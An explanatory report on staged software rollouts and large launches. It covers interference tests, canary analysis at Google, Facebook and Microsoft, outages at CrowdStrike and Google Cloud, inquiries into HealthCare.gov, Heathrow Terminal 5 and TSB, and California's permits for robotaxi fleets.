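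Without interference, the measured difference between treated and untreated users should stay about the same at every step of the rollout. In one LinkedIn experiment on a marketplace, the difference shrank as the company treated a larger share of users. In a marketplace, a tool that helps one seller win customers becomes less useful once competitors have it too. On a social network, the difference may grow, for example because people comment more when they see their friends commenting.

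Han and colleagues developed two tests to check whether such a change is more than chance. The simpler one compares matched pairs. Suppose a company gives a sales tool to 10% of its advertisers and later to 50%. An analyst pairs each advertiser who had the tool at both steps with a similar one who had it at neither, and finds that the average gap within pairs fell from ten sales to six. The analyst then randomly swaps the two steps' results within some pairs and recalculates the change. If thousands of such shuffles rarely produce a change that large, interference is the likely explanation.

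This conclusion assumes that outside events, such as a public holiday, affect all advertisers equally, and that treatment during one step does not affect results in the next. A tool that people use eagerly for a week and then forget would violate the second assumption, and the gap would shrink even if the advertisers never competed with each other.

The other test avoids both assumptions but needs more information. The analyst selects users whose own treatment stayed the same and checks whether their results changed more when more of their friends or competitors gained the feature. The analyst then shuffles the remaining users' treatments to see how often chance would produce an equally strong relationship. This requires guessing who influences whom. A wrong guess won't raise the rate of false alarms, but it can make the test miss real interference.

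These tests are easy enough to run routinely, and LinkedIn uses them to screen all its marketplace experiments. However, both can detect interference only if it affects some users more than others, which is a serious limitation for finding load-dependent failures. If a new version slows a shared database and adds half a second to every page for every user, the gap within each pair doesn't change. Shuffling doesn't reveal the slowdown either, because it changes who has the new version but not how many people have it.

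### Extrapolating to full exposure

*Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) presents a method for estimating what would happen if everyone received the treatment. The method uses the average outcome across the whole population, so in principle it can detect harm that treated and untreated users share.

Their method assigns a new feature to users at random. Suppose an error occurs only when two particular users both have the feature. If each has it with probability p, both have it with probability p². For an error that requires three users, the probability is p³. Adding up the effects of all such groups gives the average outcome as a polynomial in p, whose highest power is the size of the largest group that affects the outcome. If only single users and pairs affect it, the curve is a quadratic, and three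 measurements, including one before the rollout starts, are enough to determine it. The analyst can then calculate the average outcome when everyone has the feature (p = 1) without knowing who is connected to whom.

The method assumes that:

- The company chooses at random which users receive the feature at each step.
- Each user's outcome depends only on that user and a limited set of others, and these connections stay the same throughout.
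- Only small groups matter, and the analyst knows how large they can be.
- Apart from random noise, nothing else changes the results between steps.

When Cortez and colleagues simulated networks that met these conditions, their estimates were right on average, while the standard methods they tried were badly biased. The simulations did not test what happens when the analyst chooses the wrong kind of curve.

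A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a service has an error rate of 1.0% before a rollout, 1.1% when 10% of users have the new version, and 1.4% when 20% do. A straight line through the first two points rises by 0.1 points for each extra 10% of users, so it predicts an error rate of 2% at full exposure. A quadratic through all three points is

error rate (in %) = 1 + 10p²,

which gives 11%. The company might accept the first figure and would almost certainly stop the rollout at the second.

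The quadratic prediction is also very sensitive to small errors in measurement. It is a weighted sum of the three measured rates:

36 × 1.0 − 80 × 1.1 + 45 × 1.4 = 11.

If the middle rate were 1.2% instead of 1.1%, the prediction would fall from 11% to 3%. Even if each rate came from 100,000 independent requests, the prediction's 95% margin of error would be about 6.5 points. Reducing it to one point would take more than four million requests per step. Cortez and colleagues warn about this sensitivity when only a small share of users has the treatment, and recommend erring towards simpler curves. But a curve that is too simple biases the prediction, and more traffic doesn't correct that.

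Predicting the next step is much safer than predicting the final one. At 30% exposure, the line gives 1.3% and the quadratic gives 1.9%. With 100,000 requests per step, the quadratic's margin of error at 30% is about 0.3 percentage points. An engineer could write down both predictions, release the version to 30% of users and see which was closer. If neither was close, that would be a good reason to pause the rollout.

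Suppose a shared database handles the load until 60% of users have the new version, and then most requests start to fail. The first three error rates could still be 1.0%, 1.1% and 1.4%, and the quadratic could correctly predict the results at 30%, 40% and 50%, but no smooth curve through these points would reveal the threshold. Cortez and colleagues say that their assumption about small groups generally rules out thresholds. A shared database breaks that assumption because the outcome depends on the total number of people using the new version, so the relevant group may include every user.

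Exposing whole groups can help with some kinds of interference. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) reports that estimates may improve if the company knows something about the network and assigns the treatment to clusters of connected users. If a whole circle of friends receives a feature, its members experience nearly full exposure while the overall share of users is still small. But they still share the database with everyone else. To find the threshold before a full release, the company would need to raise exposure to 100% in a small copy of the service with a proportionally smaller database.

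## Live software rollouts and the outages they caught or missed

According to Google's chapter on canaries, most incidents at Google begin when engineers release new software or change a setting. Large internet companies make so many changes that they have long experience with staged deployment. A few have published what their canaries caught, and the companies' reports on major outages show what the canaries missed.

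### How engineers run a canary

Before a canary release, an engineer decides which machines or users will receive the change and for how long. A canary that handles only a few requests may never receive an unusual one, but a team that releases twenty versions a day can't watch each for a week. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time because overlapping canaries can distort each other's results.

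The engineer then compares the canary with the control on a few measures, perhaps a dozen at most. Google recommends measures that users would notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. Processor use is less helpful because it can rise without harming anyone. If the canary is clearly worse, the engineer rolls back the change, restoring the old version. Otherwise, the engineer releases the change to a larger group and repeats the comparison.

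Early, small stages are best for catching obvious problems such as crashes. Some measures, such as queue length, may need a larger canary or more time to give a clear signal. This makes overload harder to detect in those stages, since a growing queue is often its earliest sign.

Engineers can also replace the whole system at once and compare its behaviour before and after. In a blue/green deployment, they keep two complete copies of a service, switch all traffic to the new one, and switch back if it fails. This puts full load on the new version straight away but exposes every user to any faults. The comparison is also less reliable, because traffic changes over time. A release on a Monday might look bad only because Monday is busier than Sunday.

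At Google, a shared program makes most of the comparisons between canary and control. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) reports that the program checks hundreds of thousands of changes a day. It needs at least five minutes of data, then returns a fail if the canary is meaningfully worse than the control and a pass otherwise. Like any such comparison, it misses harm that affects both groups equally.

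Davidovič and Beyer describe a partial remedy. When engineers change the front end of a service (the part that receives users' requests), the program can also compare the back-end servers behind the canary with those behind the control. This works if different back-end servers handle the two groups' requests, but not if all requests end up at one database.

The program also learns how each service usually behaves during a release, so it doesn't repeat the same false alarms. But if engineers keep retrying a release with a real fault, the program eventually treats the fault as normal. In some incidents, engineers ignored a failed canary and released a broken version.

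Google says performance defects typically appear only under heavy load, such as when many processes try to write to a database at once. A canary handles only a small fraction of traffic, so it adds little of that load to the parts of the system it shares with the old version.

Engineers could create the missing load with artificial requests, which can run many different parts of the code but are poor at reproducing the state that a live system builds up, such as the contents of its caches. Artificial orders sent to a billing system might also charge real customers, and if engineers leave out the step that charges cards, that step remains untested. Copying real requests avoids some of these problems, but the copies can distort a shared cache, as described earlier.

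### Steering live traffic onto one part of a service

One way to reach full load without exposing every user is to run a small copy of the service with a proportionally small database. Facebook instead sent more of its real traffic to one part of the live service. *Kraken* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2016) describes the system that did this, which managed the traffic of 1.7 billion users and had been running for three years.

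Suppose a service has ten equal clusters of servers, each at 50% utilisation. Engineers can test one cluster at 90% by sending it 80% more requests than usual, diverted from the other nine, whose utilisation falls to about 46%. The total load on the service stays the same, but the test cluster carries the load of a much busier day. It also serves 18% of all requests, so a mistake would affect many people. Testing one server out of a thousand the same way would involve only 0.18% of requests, but would put almost no extra load on the parts that all the servers share.

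To keep such tests safe, Kraken checked the health of the part under test every five minutes and then set how much traffic to move, according to Colyer's (2016) summary of the Facebook paper. It began with increases of about 15% and reduced them to as little as 1% as the part approached its limits. Moving traffic too quickly could itself cause trouble, because many requests would need data that wasn't yet in the local cache.

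The two main measures of trouble were the rate of fatal errors and the response time that 99% of requests stay under. Facebook later added others, including the median queueing delay on web servers. If any measure reached its limit, Kraken stopped the test.

In one test, a cluster's response times became too long at 75% utilisation, short of the 93% target. Requests waited longer for the cache to respond as load rose, which partly explained the gap. Facebook's early tests stopped at about 70% of theoretical capacity. After engineers fixed the problems that the tests revealed, later tests routinely passed 90%. Veeraraghavan and colleagues report that Kraken improved hardware utilisation by over 20%.

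This is good evidence that live-traffic tests find load-dependent problems that don't appear under everyday traffic. It is weaker evidence about metastable failures. Kraken stopped before a system became unhealthy, so a successful test didn't show what would happen if a power cut or a sudden burst pushed the system past that point. A company also can't run such a test on a product that nobody has used yet, because there is no live traffic to steer to it.

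Facebook later expanded these tests to 80,000 a day on individual services, according to @Scale's *Live Traffic Load-Testing*, a summary of a talk about the company's methods. The machines allocated to those services made up more than a third of Facebook's total capacity. Separate tests of whole regions checked whether the services could handle high load together and found further problems with load balancing and with the capacity of particular services.

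Facebook's engineers were still looking for the best way to apply the tests to storage and other services that keep data. These services are harder to test because their behaviour depends on the data they hold, and they include the shared databases that an ordinary canary puts almost no load on.

Facebook also shut down entire data centres on purpose, which forced their traffic onto the remaining ones. Data Center Knowledge (2016) reports that the first few attempts went badly, although users didn't notice. Traffic moved chaotically, and engineers learned that balancing it during an outage was very hard. Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues later built Maelstrom, which moves traffic out of failing data centres, taking into account how services depend on each other and how much capacity each has.

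LinkedIn adopted a similar practice after artificial load tests of individual services did not give its engineers enough confidence. Kehoe's *TrafficShift* describes how they moved live traffic between data centres to imitate the load a disaster would cause.

### What automated monitoring caught at Microsoft

Live-traffic tests measure how much load a system can handle, but companies also need to notice when a particular change makes the system worse. This is difficult when many changes are under way. In 2018, Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, had more than 300 rollouts a day, and about 45% of its clusters received more than one in a day. If a machine crashed, any of several recent changes might have been responsible.

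*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system Microsoft built to identify the faulty change and stop its rollout. A fault on a machine counts as a vote against each change that reached the machine shortly before it, and as evidence in favour of any that arrived afterwards. Gandalf adds up these votes across many machines, gives more weight to faults that soon follow a change, and checks whether the fault occurs mainly where the change has been deployed. It then uses the number of machines and customers affected to decide whether to stop the rollout.

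Gandalf makes a decision in about five minutes, using faults within an hour of each change. A slower analysis uses 30 days of data. Most catastrophic problems at Azure appeared within the first hour, but some took much longer. In one case, computers began crashing 24 hours after an update to their network software, because the update had left one hardware revision with old firmware. Gandalf traced the crashes to the right update, even though many others were in progress, and stopped it at the canary stage.

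In another case, Gandalf tried to stop an update to the service that handles customers' requests for computing power. The team was sure that the errors had another cause, and the release manager overrode the decision. Gandalf flagged the update again at the next stage, and the team then discovered that the update had caused the errors. The stages were useful partly because they gave the engineers a second chance to take the warning seriously.

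Between January and November 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software on the machines that host customers' programs. About 92% of its alarms for these updates were genuine. Li and colleagues also report that its recall (the share of real problems it caught) was 100%, because no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage. This calculation is generous, since it ignores any bad update that Gandalf missed but that caused less damage.

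Gandalf monitored over 1,200 regional deployments of the services that manage those machines and raised 39 alarms, two of them false. It missed two genuine problems, so it caught 37 out of 39, or about 95%. Li and colleagues report 99.8%, which is roughly the result of counting the two misses against all 1,200 deployments, including the many that had no fault to find.

Of the rollouts that Gandalf flagged as suspicious, it stopped 99.2% before they reached the main production regions, so the early stages exposed most of the problems it eventually detected. The figure excludes faults that Gandalf never detected, so it isn't the share of all faults that the early stages exposed.

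The most common problems were updates that didn't work with older hardware or software, and updates that broke the agreed way for components to communicate. A small stage can reveal both if it includes the right mixture of machines and services. Li and colleagues don't count how many of the failures depended on load, so their results are much better evidence about incompatibilities than about overload.

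Microsoft Azure has presented Gandalf as part of a wider set of automated tools. Staged deployment is also harder when a single change affects many services. Uber analysed 500,000 changes to shared code and found that 1.4% affected more than 100 services and 0.3% affected more than 1,000. If a thousand services each begin a small canary on the same morning, the change is already widespread. Many of the services can detect a bad version and roll it back automatically, but some may fail to detect it.

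### Three ways past the stages

Outages can get past staged deployment in three ways. Engineers may not stage the change, or the stages may never run the faulty code. The failure may also come from full load or from the attempt to recover, so it can't occur in a small stage. The table sorts two major outages into these classes. The Google Cloud outage appears in all three because it involved several changes and a difficult recovery.

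| Class | Change or event | What happened before the failure | What could have revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not staged | CrowdStrike's security content, July 2024 | The file passed an automatic check and went out without a staged rollout | Sending it to a few machines first |
| Not staged | Google Cloud's policy data, June 2025 | The data reached every region within seconds | Sending it to one region first |
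| Staged, but the faulty code never ran | Google Cloud's new quota checks, May 2025 | The code went to one region after another, but no policy triggered the fault | Adding a policy with blank fields in the first region |
| Load or recovery | Google Cloud's restart in its us-central1 region, June 2025 | The database handled normal operation | Restarting the service at full size, with engineers ready to intervene |

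### A change that nobody staged

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. It updates the program itself occasionally, but more often sends out small files of new instructions that let the program recognise new kinds of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the file it released on 19 July 2024 was meant to collect information about possible new attack techniques.

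CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what went wrong:

1. In February, CrowdStrike released a version of the program that could check communication between other programs on the same computer. The definition of this check listed 21 pieces of information, but the code supplied only 20.
2. In tests, and in the first instruction files that customers received, the rule for the 21st item was a wildcard, which accepts anything. The program therefore never needed to look for the missing item.
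3. One of the new rules in July required a particular value for the 21st item. An automatic check approved it because that check also assumed that there would be 21 items.
4. When Windows next reported communication between programs, CrowdStrike's software tried to read the missing item. It read memory beyond the end of its list, and the whole computer crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. By then, it had crashed more than eight million devices, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one in every thousand of those devices, about 8,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped the rollout. Every device with the affected version had the fault, so it would have appeared in the first group without heavy load or a rare coincidence.

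CrowdStrike has since added a canary stage followed by a series of larger groups, with a waiting period after each. Customers can also choose when and where to install new instructions. Waiting leaves computers later in the queue without the new protection for longer, but even a short pause would probably have prevented most of these crashes.

Several earlier instruction files had been released successfully, but all of them used the wildcard, so no number of similar releases would have shown that the July file was safe. Certification had the same gap because it tested each version of the program with the instruction files available at the time, before the faulty file existed.

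### A staged change whose faulty code never ran

On 29 May 2025, Google added new checks to Service Control, the system that decides whether a customer's request to Google Cloud is within quota. According to Google's incident report, quoted by Willison (2025), engineers released the new code region by region. The faulty part would run only after a particular kind of policy change. No such change happened during the rollout, so every stage succeeded without testing the new checks.

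On 12 June, a new policy containing blank fields entered the system. The database copied it around the world within seconds, because Google manages quotas globally. Service Control read the blank fields in each region, tried to use the missing data, and crashed. It then restarted, read the same policy, and crashed again.

Google had taken one precaution, a switch that could turn off the new checks. But the code had no feature flag, according to the copy of the report that Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, posted on its status page. A feature flag lets engineers install new code inactive and then activate it for one region or group at a time. With a flag, Google could have limited the crash to one region by activating the checks there first and testing a policy that used them.

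Staging the code therefore helped little, because the data that activated it was not staged. Configuration changes can cause the same problem. Less than four weeks earlier, one had mistakenly disabled a feature flag in another part of Google's cloud. Google Cloud (2025) reports that the resulting problems with customers' virtual machines lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes.

### A recovery that overloaded the system

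Google's engineers identified the cause of the June crash within 10 minutes and turned off the new checks within 40, according to Cyber Security News. Most regions recovered within two hours. In us-central1, a major region, the recovery caused another failure.

As the many copies of Service Control in that region restarted, they all requested data from the database at about the same time, and it couldn't handle all the requests. Service Control also lacked randomised exponential backoff, a common precaution in which each program waits longer after every failed attempt and varies the wait at random. Without it, programs that fail at the same time tend to retry simultaneously.

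A hypothetical example shows why size matters. Suppose each copy of a program makes ten requests when it starts, and the database can answer 1,000 requests a second. If 50 copies start in the same second, they make 500 requests, which the database can handle. If 1,000 copies start in the same second, they make 10,000 requests, ten times the database's limit. Spreading those 1,000 starts evenly over 20 seconds would reduce the load to 500 requests a second, the same as with 50 copies.

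The same code crashed in all of Google's regions, and engineers applied the same remedy, but us-central1 took much longer to recover. Regions differ in more than size, so this doesn't prove that size alone caused the slower recovery. But it suggests that a successful practice recovery in a smaller region could have been misleading.

The outage lasted from 10:51 until 18:18 Pacific time and affected more than 50 of Google's cloud services, BTW Media reports. Turning off the faulty checks removed the original cause within the first hour, but the overload continued, as in the metastable failures described earlier.

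A small canary couldn't have revealed this problem, because it would have restarted too few copies to strain the database. Engineers could have looked for it by deliberately restarting the service in a full-sized region. That would be risky, although Facebook's planned shutdowns of entire data centres show that a company can run tests on this scale. With much less effort, they could also have read the code and noticed that it lacked randomised waiting.

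### Why outages don't give a detection rate

Public reports cover many of the largest failures that canaries missed but very few of the ones they caught. When a canary works, an engineer withdraws the change, a few users may notice an error, and the company has little reason to publish anything.

Outage reports alone don't show what share of dangerous changes canaries catch. With ten serious outages in a year, the catch rate would be 90% if canaries stopped 90 other dangerous changes, and 99% if they stopped 990.

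Even with access to Google's own records, Davidovič and Beyer's team couldn't tell how serious an outage would have been if the company's canary program had not stopped it. The team considered letting some failed canaries continue as an experiment, but didn't expect a clear result because so many things affect the size of an outage.

Instead, the team read reports on large outages and looked for any that an extra feature in the program could have prevented. This helped the team improve the program and estimate the value of particular features. The team also estimated that the program had probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough to require a written review. Groups at Google that didn't use the program had noticeably more of these reviews, though they may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they tested their software.

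Microsoft's figures of 37 problems caught and two missed are closer to a detection rate, but they cover only one set of services and only problems that somebody eventually identified. Neither company reports how well its canaries detect load-dependent failures in particular. If such failures account for one in a hundred bad releases, canaries could miss all of them and still catch 99% of bad releases.

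## Inquiries into large launches that had been tried at small scale

Official inquiries partly fill this gap because investigators can obtain internal documents about both the trials and the failure. Inquiries into a website, an airport terminal and a bank's new computer system are especially informative because all three opened to very large numbers of people after some kind of rehearsal.

HealthCare.gov, the US government's website for buying health insurance, opened on 1 October 2013 to residents of 36 states. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the US health department's watchdog, interviewed 86 people about the launch. It found that 250,000 people were on the site at once, about five times as many as officials had expected. Outages began within two hours, and only six people managed to apply and choose a plan that day.

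Heathrow's Terminal 5 opened on 27 March 2008. BAA owned the airport, and British Airways operated from the new terminal. The House of Commons Transport Committee investigated and found that the disruption affected 36,584 passengers and that staff had to sort 23,205 bags by hand, according to The Register's *MPs decry Heathrow T5 fiasco* (2008). Travel Weekly reports that the airline cancelled more than 500 flights in the first few days.

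TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform over the weekend of 20–22 April 2018. Sabis, a subsidiary of TSB's Spanish owner Sabadell, had built the platform. Afterwards, up to 1.9 million customers couldn't bank online, some for several weeks, according to BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. TSB commissioned an inquiry from the law firm Slaughter and May, and two financial regulators carried out their own.

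| Launch | What the organisers tried first | Numbers at launch | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov, 2013 | A limited performance test five days earlier, but no full end-to-end test | 250,000 simultaneous users, compared with about 50,000 expected | The login system and the insurance software behind it |
| Heathrow Terminal 5, 2008 | The baggage system at full load, about 20 times | 36,584 passengers affected | Baggage handling, security searches and car parking |
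| TSB, 2018 | A pilot with more than 1,600 employees, plus nine dress rehearsals and early transfers of services | About 5 million customers | Online banking, then phone lines and branches |

### Problems the trials could not show

TSB's pilot had about one participant for every 3,100 customers. Computer Weekly reports that Slaughter and May concluded the live trials were too small to reveal the problems that would arise with the whole customer base.

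The bank had also moved some services early, including cash machines, card payments, mortgages and the mobile app (TSB, 2019). But these steps added one service at a time, and the bank then moved nearly all its customers' accounts in a single weekend. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), an internal audit examined the services already running but did not make clear that they were technically simpler and relied on fewer suppliers than the full platform.

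The most important fault was in the two new data centres, which were supposed to be identical and to serve customers at the same time (an "active-active" arrangement). Inconsistent settings in some of their components made online and mobile banking unavailable for periods after the move. TSB had planned load tests of the two centres working together, but cut them back around the end of February 2018. The Financial Conduct Authority concluded that the planned tests would probably have found the fault. According to BBC News, TSB accepts that they might have.

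The early transfers contributed to this omission. TSB and Sabis had no separate environment for performance tests, so they ran them in the data centres that were already serving customers. Tech Monitor reports that Slaughter and May found that the need to protect those services limited the tests TSB and Sabis could run. TSB considered the risk of disrupting live services but not the risk of leaving the two centres untested together. Facebook limited a similar risk of disruption in its live-traffic tests by raising the load gradually.

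A pilot of 1,600 people also couldn't show what would happen when online banking failed for the whole bank. Customers who couldn't log in phoned instead, and those who couldn't get through went to branches. TSB's phone lines and branches also had problems, which the extra demand made worse.

Even if the pilot had reproduced the original fault, it would not have revealed the call centre overload. If the online failure had affected the same proportion of pilot users, 38%, about 600 employees would have lost access. If 1% of them had phoned in the same hour, the call centre would have received six extra calls. The same percentages of five million customers give 19,000 calls.

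The trials of Heathrow's baggage system were large enough but covered too little. BAA's chief executive, Colin Matthews, told MPs that the company had tested the system at full load about 20 times, according to TravelMole's *BAA accepts some blame for Terminal 5 fiasco*. But a baggage system also needs staff who know where to go, how to load the bags and what to do when something goes wrong, and more tests of the machinery would not have taught them this. The committee attributed most of the terminal's problems to poor communication between BAA and British Airways, or to inadequate staff training and system testing by British Airways, according to UK Parliament's *Heathrow Terminal 5* (2008).

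HealthCare.gov's login system had a similar gap. Its contractor, QSSI, didn't know that every visitor would have to use it, and expected many people to browse insurance plans without an account, using a separate tool. But the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, postponed that tool shortly before the launch, and it would have required an account anyway. Even if QSSI had tested the login system thoroughly at the load it expected, the system could still have been far too small.

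The login failure then hid a larger problem. Developers had to use the same login system to reach the rest of the site, so they couldn't properly examine the insurance software until they had fixed the login. They eventually found that some operations made over 100 database requests when one or two would have been enough, and that the data returned was about ten times its ideal size. Together, these defects could make a single operation retrieve 500 to 1,000 times as much data as necessary.

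Here, a test with one user could have revealed the problem if engineers had counted the database requests. The waste occurred every time those operations ran, but it caused a visible failure only under load. A small trial can show how much work each user creates, even when the total is too small to overload anything.

A rehearsal at full expected load would have been valuable, but officials expected only about 50,000 simultaneous users. Even in December, after two months of repairs, the site could handle only somewhat more than 35,000 without crashing, about a seventh of the number on opening day. By then, CMS could hold visitors in an online waiting room when the site was full, a form of load shedding. On the busiest deadline day that month, the site had 49,156 simultaneous users. HealthCare.gov therefore recovered partly because engineers improved it and partly because traffic never returned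 to its opening-day level that winter.

### Problems that people saw before the launch

Other problems were visible before launch, and the organisers went ahead anyway. CMS received 18 documented warnings about HealthCare.gov between July 2011 and July 2013. An early version of the account system, due in July 2013, was late and performed badly. A week after the planned release date, CMS staff had found 105 defects in it. One official later called this "our first inkling into how bad things were".

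CMS also knew by August that it couldn't finish testing the site before October. It removed features to save time, but the HHS Office of Inspector General found no serious discussion of delaying the launch. The law required insurance coverage to begin by 1 January, but some staff wrongly believed that it required the site to open on 1 October. Others feared that a delay would encourage Congress to repeal the programme.

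Five days before the launch, a performance test showed that the site could support far fewer simultaneous users than planned. CMS asked its hosting company to double the computing capacity within 72 hours, and the company more than doubled it. Further tests showed a large improvement, and an official reported that capacity was no longer a critical problem.

This response was quick, but it treated the problem mainly as a shortage of computers. Doubling the computers can make up for software that does twice as much work as necessary, but some of this software was making at least 50 times as many database requests as it should. The test had found a real problem, but too little time remained to find the cause.

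TSB had evidence that its timetable was unrealistic. In September 2017, consultants projected from the previous five months' progress that one important group of tests would take 33 weeks, or 23 weeks if reduced to 38,848 tests. The bank's new plan contained slightly more tests than the reduced set and started later, but still had most of them finishing by the end of 2017. The testing continued into April 2018 and ended only after TSB had postponed some features.

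The plan also contained rules meant to protect the bank from the pressure of its own deadline. One required a separate phase of regression testing, which repeats earlier tests to check that new code hasn't broken anything. Another required a clean test of the data transfer before the dress rehearsals began. TSB departed from both and ran more work in parallel than its rules recommended. It completed the last tests the day before deciding to go ahead.

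TSB had made these decisions harder by announcing dates early. In September 2017, it told the public that the move would happen in the first quarter of 2018, although it hadn't finished working out whether that was possible. In February, Sabadell told investors the exact weekend.

Terminal 5 was handed over late, and Willie Walsh, the chief executive of British Airways, conceded that this had compromised staff training, according to Travel Weekly. The committee's report described the terminal at its opening as "still a building site" where baggage was concerned. The committee's chair, Louise Ellman, said that MPs were struck by how much BAA had been "hoping for the best", as quoted in Building's *Commons report slams BA and BAA for 'serious failings'*.

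It matters who saw each problem. Matthews told MPs that he didn't know the terminal wasn't ready, and the two companies held joint operations meetings only after things had gone wrong. At CMS, one set of consultants' reports went only to technical staff and another only to senior officials. According to QA Financial's account of the Slaughter and May report, TSB's platform had more than 2,000 defects when it went live, but the bank's board had heard of only about 800. Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019) quotes one board member as saying that the choice to test only one of the two data centres "was kept from me".

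TSB's board disputes parts of the report. It says it relied on a large amount of evidence that the bank was ready, including successful rehearsals and written assurances from suppliers. However, the Financial Conduct Authority found that the letter from Sabis and most of the other suppliers' confirmations listed unfinished tasks or tests, and that some of their statements only expressed good intentions. A board could mistake such a letter for a test result in good faith.

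The data-centre fault is hard to classify. Nobody seems to have seen it before the launch, so a larger trial would have helped, but TSB had planned a suitable trial and then cut it. Similarly, CMS never completed an end-to-end test of HealthCare.gov because the parts arrived too late. In both cases the organisers knew, or could have known, that they lacked the evidence these tests would have provided.

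When managers override a problem that a trial has already found, the fault is in their decision, and a different trial design will not fix it. A larger pilot at TSB might have found 3,000 defects instead of 2,000, and the bank could still have gone ahead. Setting rules in advance makes the results harder to ignore, but the people who write the rules can also waive them, as TSB's own rules show.

Staging the launch itself could still have limited the damage. CMS might have opened HealthCare.gov in one or two states first. One health department official said afterwards that "launching to 300 million Americans on day one was a crazy idea". TSB would also have needed a way to return customers to the old platform, but the Prudential Regulation Authority, the other regulator that investigated, describes the move off that platform as irreversible. If a bank moves 5% of its customers and can't move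 them back, it limits how many people have problems but can't fix those problems by withdrawing the change.

### A terminal that opened in steps

Heathrow's new Terminal 2 opened in June 2014 with flights from one airline, United. Other airlines moved in over the following months. The opening went smoothly, and people often contrast it with Terminal 5's.

Opening in this way gave staff time to learn the building with real passengers and bags while it was still fairly empty. If something had gone badly wrong, the airport could have delayed the next airline's move. Each move also added load, so the airport could look for growing queues before the terminal was full. This is much closer to a staged software release than running 20 tests of a baggage system before opening day is.

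But one success is very weak evidence that the steps prevented a failure. After a single success, the calculation behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of 95% on the failure rate. Even if 19 out of 20 such openings went wrong, a single opening would still have a 5% chance of going smoothly.

Terminal 2 also had the advantage of opening after Terminal 5. BAA (2008) said it had already made changes in response to Terminal 5, six years before Terminal 2 opened. Better training, closer cooperation with airlines or a finished building might have been enough for Terminal 2 to open smoothly on a single day. Because the two terminals differed in all these ways, comparing them can't isolate the effect of opening in steps.

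### Launches that never had an inquiry

Inquiries, like companies' outage reports, cover failures and not successful launches, so they can't show how often a disastrous launch follows a clean pilot.

The same problem affects warnings. Suppose 100 large projects go live, 80 of them after serious written warnings. Ten fail, all of them among those 80. An inquiry into each failure would find ignored warnings, and readers might conclude that managers should have stopped. But 70 of the 80 projects with warnings succeeded, so a warning alone would have been a poor reason to expect failure.

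This may help explain how experienced officials misjudged HealthCare.gov. CMS had launched another large website, for Medicare's prescription drug benefit, three weeks late after several postponements, and fixed problems afterward. One official recalled a sense before HealthCare.gov opened that "it is always like this on major projects". If earlier projects had looked equally alarming and turned out well, the warnings would have seemed less informative at the time than they do in the inspector general's report.

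Inquiries are more reliable about how a particular failure happened than about which warnings or trial results should stop a launch. The finding about TSB's data centres, for example, identifies a specific fault, the test that could have exposed it and the decision to reduce that test. To learn what should stop a launch, investigators would also have to examine successful launches in similar detail, including those that went ahead with unfinished tests and long lists of defects.

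## Driverless-car fleets that grew in steps

Robotaxis reached the public much more gradually than HealthCare.gov or TSB's new platform. In California, two state agencies control the steps. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers.

### Permits that count miles and districts

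In California, a manufacturer must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each test phase must now cover at least 50,000 miles for ordinary cars, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

The commission adds its own steps. Huneycutt (2026) explains in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* that companies in the commission's pilot programme may carry passengers but not charge them. To charge fares with nobody at the wheel, a company needs a DMV permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan. The commissioners vote on the first application, and their staff can approve later expansions.

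Waymo received its first approval of this kind in August 2023, for San Francisco and part of neighbouring San Mateo County. Approvals for parts of Los Angeles, San José and other areas followed in 2024, 2025 and August 2026. These approvals enlarged the territory but didn't limit the number of cars in it.

The mileage rule doesn't address fleet size either. One car driving 200 miles a day would complete a test phase in 250 days without ever meeting another car of its kind. That may reveal faults in a single car, but it gives almost no evidence of how hundreds of them would behave in one city.

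San Francisco raised this problem in 2023, when three city agencies asked the commission to reconsider its approval of Waymo because it let the company operate "with no limitations on geographic area, service hours, or fleet size". San Francisco (2023) wanted the commission to approve growth in increments, based on performance so far, and to collect more data. The city had logged almost 600 incidents involving driverless cars from Waymo and its rival Cruise in the year to June 2023, and firefighters had written 55 reports of interference with their work.

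The city also warned that the number and impact of incidents might grow faster than the fleet. It had no model to support this, but the blackout two years later suggests the warning was sound.

Three of the commissioners who voted for the approval said the companies had met the existing rules, which set no thresholds for past performance. One of them, Darcie Houck, also asked staff for options to limit the number of cars if obstructions increased. The approval stayed in force and was later modified.

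### The blackout of 20 December 2025

The blackout began with a fire at a substation, and traffic lights started going dark around noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

Waymo (2026) told the commission that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours, until about 5 PM, when requests rose far above their usual number and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. At 5:55 PM Waymo suspended its service and tried to park its cars or return them to its depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

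Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppages, which California defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these, the car ended up driving on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency workers retrieved it. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

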